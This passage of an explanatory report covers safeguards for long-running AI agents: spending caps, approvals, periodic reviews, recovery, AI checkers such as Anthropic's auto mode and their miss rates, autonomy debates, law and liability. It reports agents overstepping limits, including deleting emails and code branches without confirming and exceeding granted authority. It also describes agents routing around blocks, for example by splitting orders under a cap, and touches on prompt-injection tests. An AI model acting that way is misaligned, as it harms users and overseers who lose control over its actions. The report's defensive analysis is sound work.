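| Validation | A comparison of the order with the original part request and the supplier's quote | The checker reads only the agent's summary |
| Recovery | A way to cancel or return the bearings, and a person whose job it is | The agent notices a problem and orders again, so the company pays twice |
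| Contestation | A way for the supplier or the factory to dispute the order | Nobody outside the purchasing office can find out who is responsible |

A company can have all seven safeguards and still fail if they don't work together. For example, it might require approval before the agent deletes a file but not before it sends an order, or have a checker that can't stop anything. The harder an action's effects are to repair, the more checking it deserves beforehand. Shi and DiFranzo don't want seven approval requests for every action, and reading a price list may need only a line in a log.

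A way to contest the agent's decisions is easy to overlook because the person harmed may never have used the agent. If the agent wrongly cancels a small supplier's standing order, the supplier can't see the agent's log or instructions. To contest the cancellation, the supplier needs an order number and the name of someone who can reverse it.

### What companies and researchers disclose

Shi and DiFranzo looked for these safeguards in 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 others, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

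| Safeguard | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool controls | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Activity records | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Placement of checks | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to contest | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Most documents mentioned relevant safeguards but gave too little detail to judge them. A document might promise human review without specifying whether it comes before or after the action. Only one paper described a clear way to contest a decision, and it covered contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

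The audit measures what the documents disclose, so it can't show how many companies have these safeguards or whether they work. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in technical detail, and one person did all the coding. A paper about how well an agent navigates websites also has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the 17 other documents were no better. One was clear about where checks come, one about independent validation, one about contesting and none about recovery. The audit is decent evidence that outsiders can't judge most agents' safeguards from public documents. A company that wants to leave an agent running would have to ask the vendor or test the safeguards itself.

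### Limits on money, time and access

The simplest safeguard is a limit that holds however badly the agent misjudges things. The company could give its agent a payment card with a daily cap, a login that works only with approved suppliers, and an authorization that expires. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the agent can waste at most $35,000 before anyone looks if spending is reviewed weekly, or about $150,000 if it is reviewed monthly. The cap works even against failures nobody has thought of, but it doesn't limit the cost of a factory standing idle because the agent ordered too little.

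A limit is much weaker if it exists only as an instruction. Summer Yue of Meta, the safety researcher whose agent deleted emails without confirming, had relied on an instruction. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the instruction apparently dropped out when the agent condensed her large inbox to fit its working memory, and that she had to run to the computer it was using because she couldn't stop it from her phone. If the agent's login had allowed it to read emails but not delete them, it couldn't have deleted any, even after losing the instruction. The same article describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

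Limits on single actions can also fail to limit the total. If orders above $10,000 need approval, the agent can spend $12,000 without approval by placing two orders for $6,000. It may do this without intending to evade the rule. When auto mode blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed, and placing smaller orders is an obvious alternative for a purchasing agent. The company therefore also needs a cap on total spending.

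People also loosen limits over time. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had nearly equivalent rules. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time. Under this approach, a year of ordering bearings well would not qualify the purchasing agent to sign contracts.

The harness also needs a rule for when nobody is there to give permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness called Crewroom that then refuses every shell command that does more than read. This is safe but restrictive, and its developer had to give test tasks standing permission to run the other commands they needed. Most useful unattended agents will need such permissions too, and a cautious default protects only against commands that those permissions don't cover.

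Fixed rules can restrict an agent without slowing it down. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), an agent had to find and move objects, and rules that rejected unworkable actions raised the number of tasks it completed from 21 to 31 out of 32. One rule rejected 186 actions, and after 168 of those rejections the agent looked around or searched. But the researchers had developed the rules on these same tasks, and buying parts offers fewer cases where a simple rule can identify a pointless action.

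### Approval before an irreversible action

Approving every action tires people, so approvals are more useful when a company reserves them for actions that nobody can undo. Such actions were rare in Anthropic's sample, so many agents would seldom have to wait for approval. An agent that answers email can't take back any reply, but its owner might let it send standard acknowledgements on its own and require approval for any reply that promises a refund.

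Even with a filter that approves routine actions, a person may still have too many requests to review. According to Anthropic, before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small AI model approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and a tenth of them still went to a person, that person would have 100 requests to read each day.

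The timing of checks matters as much as their number. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) distinguishes checks after the work is over, checks when the agent claims to have finished, and checks while it is still working. Only a check while the agent is still working can stop an order before it goes out. A check that waits for the agent to claim it has finished doesn't help when the task never ends.

The request also has to show what will happen. Shi and DiFranzo suggest displaying the exact order, final price, people affected and any restrictions, since "Shall I proceed?" gives the manager nothing to judge. Somebody must also decide which actions count as irreversible, and the answer can change. One supplier may accept cancellations until the truck leaves, while another charges as soon as it receives the order.

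Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the person who approves the work from anyone who benefits when it goes ahead. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on fast deliveries is a poor choice to decide whether an order should wait.

### A forced stop for work that never ends

An endless task has no final result to review, but the company can require periodic reviews instead. Suppose the purchasing agent's authorization expires every Friday at noon, and the agent can't place more orders until the manager reviews the week's purchasing and renews the authorization. This keeps the manager in the loop each week without making individual orders wait for approval. If the manager forgets the review, purchasing stops, whereas the agent would keep ordering if the manager had only a calendar reminder.

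The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that time limits help. The attack faded partly because the agents' runs ended, although nobody had set their length with that attack in mind.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do damage. If the harness halts between sending an order and recording it, the company may not know whether it has bought the bearings. Durable execution reduces this risk, and a company can test for it. For example, Crewroom's developer killed the harness four seconds into a 30-second command and then resumed the session.

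The review also has to be short enough for someone to do properly. If the agent places 300 orders a month and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 25 hours, while checking a random sample of 30 takes two and a half. The sample has about an 80% chance of including a wrong order if 5% of the orders are wrong, but only a 27% chance if 1% are. So the manager should also check every large order and look at the month's orders side by side. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions as a batch, which would show that the agent had bought the same bolts twice even if each order looked fine separately.

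This safeguard fails if the manager renews the authorization without reading anything, which is more likely when the factory needs parts that afternoon. The company can reduce the pressure by letting the agent keep buying its usual parts from its usual suppliers, up to a small cap, until the review is done. It can also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, one of several warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues list. They caution that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge employees' performance instead.

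### Agents that stop when they are unsure

Developers can also train an agent to stop on its own. *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing rather than guessing. In its example, an agent is filing travel expenses when a hotel bill is rejected for exceeding a cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

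An agent can fill some gaps in a plan by looking up facts, but others depend on what the user wants. An agent that asks about every gap has little autonomy, but it will sometimes do the wrong thing if it never asks. Anthropic describes striking this balance as one of the harder unsolved problems in developing agents.

Having the agent ask a person about its doubts works only when it has them. If its notes contain a wrong part number, it may confidently order the wrong bearings. The company also has to decide what the agent should do when nobody answers. The agent could wait, ask someone else or take whichever option is easiest to reverse. If it is told only to "use your judgment", it could go ahead without an answer, and asking would make no difference.

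### Undoing what the agent did

Shi and DiFranzo distinguish retrying from recovery, because a second attempt leaves the effects of the first in place and may add to them. Restoring an old copy of a file doesn't retract an email already sent about it. They suggest deciding beforehand, for each kind of action, whether the company can reverse it, pause it or only compensate for it.

The data needed for recovery must also be kept where the agent can't delete it. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the data needed to restore it. A backup that the agent can delete protects against disk failure but not against deletion by the agent. Telling the agent not to delete the backup doesn't remove its ability to do so.

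Undoing work can itself cause harm. If the company restores yesterday's purchasing records to remove one bad order, it also loses its records of today's good orders, which the suppliers still have. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a system that puts suspect work in a queue, where a person decides whether to reverse it. This prevents hasty reversals, but the bad order stays in force until somebody reads the queue.

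### A second AI as the checker

People are slow and get tired, so developers increasingly have one AI system check another. Anthropic built auto mode to catch actions that go beyond what the user intended. In one such incident that Anthropic logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server.

Anthropic tested auto mode against 1,053 paid professional testers who were doing programming work. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These rates are far below those in the experiments on human checking described earlier. Likely reasons are that the single bad request came among dozens of harmless ones and that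 the testers were not working on their own projects.

Having a person check the commands that auto mode allowed would have helped very little. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

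Auto mode looks much less reliable in some other tests. gu-log (2026) reports the results Anthropic published when it introduced the feature in March, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test from that spring. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the system and helped Anthropic strengthen it.

| What auto mode had to stop | Share it missed |
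|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the study with testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped | 17% |
| 142 overreaching actions in the stress test | 81% |

The stress test varied how many things an action would affect and how risky the setting was. An action that changes 40 records when the user meant one can look normal, while a command that wipes a server is obviously dangerous. Similarly, an AI checker would probably stop the purchasing agent from emptying the company's bank account but might well allow a normal-looking order for the wrong bearings.

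The designers of a checker also have to balance misses against false alarms. In Anthropic's March figures, the first stage of auto mode missed 6.6% of the real overstepping actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The full system wrongly flagged only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overstepping ones.

A checker can share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 10 orders in 1,000 wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those, so one bad order gets through on average. If two of the 10 come from a false entry in notes that both the agent and the checker read, and the checker always misses those two but still misses only a tenth of the other eight, the average rises to 2.8. Adding a second checker that reads the same notes would reduce it only to about 2.1. If the checkers' mistakes were unrelated to each other and to the agent's, two checkers would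 let through an average of only 0.1 bad orders.

A checker that uses a different company's model may not solve this, because it could still read the same false notes. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking what evidence a checker gets and how it differs from the agent's. For the bearings, the harness could give the checker the factory's original request and the supplier's quote directly. An ordinary program could then compare the part numbers, and no argument would make it accept a mismatch. However, it couldn't judge whether the factory needed 2,000 bearings.

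Attackers may also try to control the agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. In tests by the company Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models provided most of the protection. A checker made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

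Anthropic paid for these tests and sells the product. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How much autonomy to allow

Some researchers think no set of safeguards justifies full autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the fourth level, the model chooses among the tools it has and decides whether to keep going. At the fifth, which the paper defines as full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits people have set.

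"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" mainly argues that human-made limits cover only what people foresaw, while a fully autonomous agent can keep creating new ways to act outside them. Actions that seem safe on their own may also cause harm in combination. The paper reviews 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and finds that giving agents more control increases many risks, while full autonomy has no clear benefit that more limited agents lack. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, so the incident supports the use of independent evidence as strongly as it supports human involvement.

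The paper draws on product descriptions and earlier research and does not measure how often agents cause harm at each level. Under its definition of full autonomy, a purchasing agent that uses only the tools its company gave it stays at the fourth level even if it runs for ten years. An agent that escapes its limits by writing a program could reach the fifth level within seconds. A ban on full autonomy would therefore still let companies run agents indefinitely, as long as they kept fixed limits around them.

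Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted by Resilient Cyber, that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that it matters more whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the first claim, since people who approved requests one after another stopped very few dangerous commands. It didn't test whether monitoring works better, because nobody in it was trying to monitor a long run and interrupt it at the right moment.

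Mitchell and colleagues accept agents over which people keep some control, and Anthropic wants people to be able to intervene. In principle, both could accept a purchasing agent that needs approval for large orders and has a cap on the rest. They disagree over whether people who are rarely needed will still be able to step in when it matters. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. They think better tools would help, but that no screen design can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the work.

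They also reject the idea that oversight will become unnecessary once developers train agents to want the right things, because nobody has shown that developers can do this. If they are right, a company that relies on intervention has to show that its staff can intervene, for example by testing them with planted mistakes. That seems fair, because the company chose to remove the other checks.

### What the law requires

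Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, resist automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. The Act also requires businesses that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable skills and authority. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could be enough if that person can actually stop the system.

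Euronews (2025) gives analyzing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. An agent that orders bearings is very unlikely to count as high-risk, but the same agent would if the company had it rank job applicants. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, says a business takes on a developer's duties if it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. The business could then have to meet Article 14's design requirements itself.

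Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay didn't change the oversight duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as toys.

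American states have focused on the developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting on January 1, 2027. California already requires reports within 15 days. A deadline helps only after somebody has discovered the incident, and OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

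| Rule | When it applies | Does it reach a company that uses a purchasing agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Now | Yes, if the company is in the EU |
| EU human oversight of high-risk AI | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it also uses AI for a high-risk purpose |
| California incident reports | Now | No, only large AI developers |
| New York incident reports | January 2027 | No, only large AI developers |
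| Illinois independent audits | 2028 | No, only large AI developers |

The EU duty in the first row is also weaker than it was. Businesses once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. So these laws let most companies with an agent in purchasing or customer service decide which human checks to use.

### Who pays when an unattended agent does harm

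The company that runs an agent will usually be the first to be held responsible for what it does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong bearings, the company probably has to pay the supplier. Similarly, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

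The company might recover some of its loss from the agent's developer, but software contracts often cap what the developer owes. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and let people claim compensation for injury, property damage or loss of data without proving negligence. The rules wouldn't help a manufacturer that had paid for the wrong parts, because they protect only individuals.

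Jarmak argues that responsibility should fall only on people who have control. A contract could follow that principle by making the vendor pay if a spending cap fails and the company pay if it set the cap too high. Each side would then have a reason to maintain the safeguard it controls. That reason is missing when most of the loss falls on outsiders, as in the example of the $200 job.

Insurance may cover less than a company expects. General liability policies mostly cover injury and damage to other people's property, and cyber policies mostly cover break-ins. A valid order for the wrong bearings, placed by the company's own agent, may not fall under either. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

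In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy wouldn't cover losses from an agent that keeps making mistakes at its usual rate. The company using the agent bears those losses itself, and the daily cap on the agent's payment card limits how much the company can lose before the next review.
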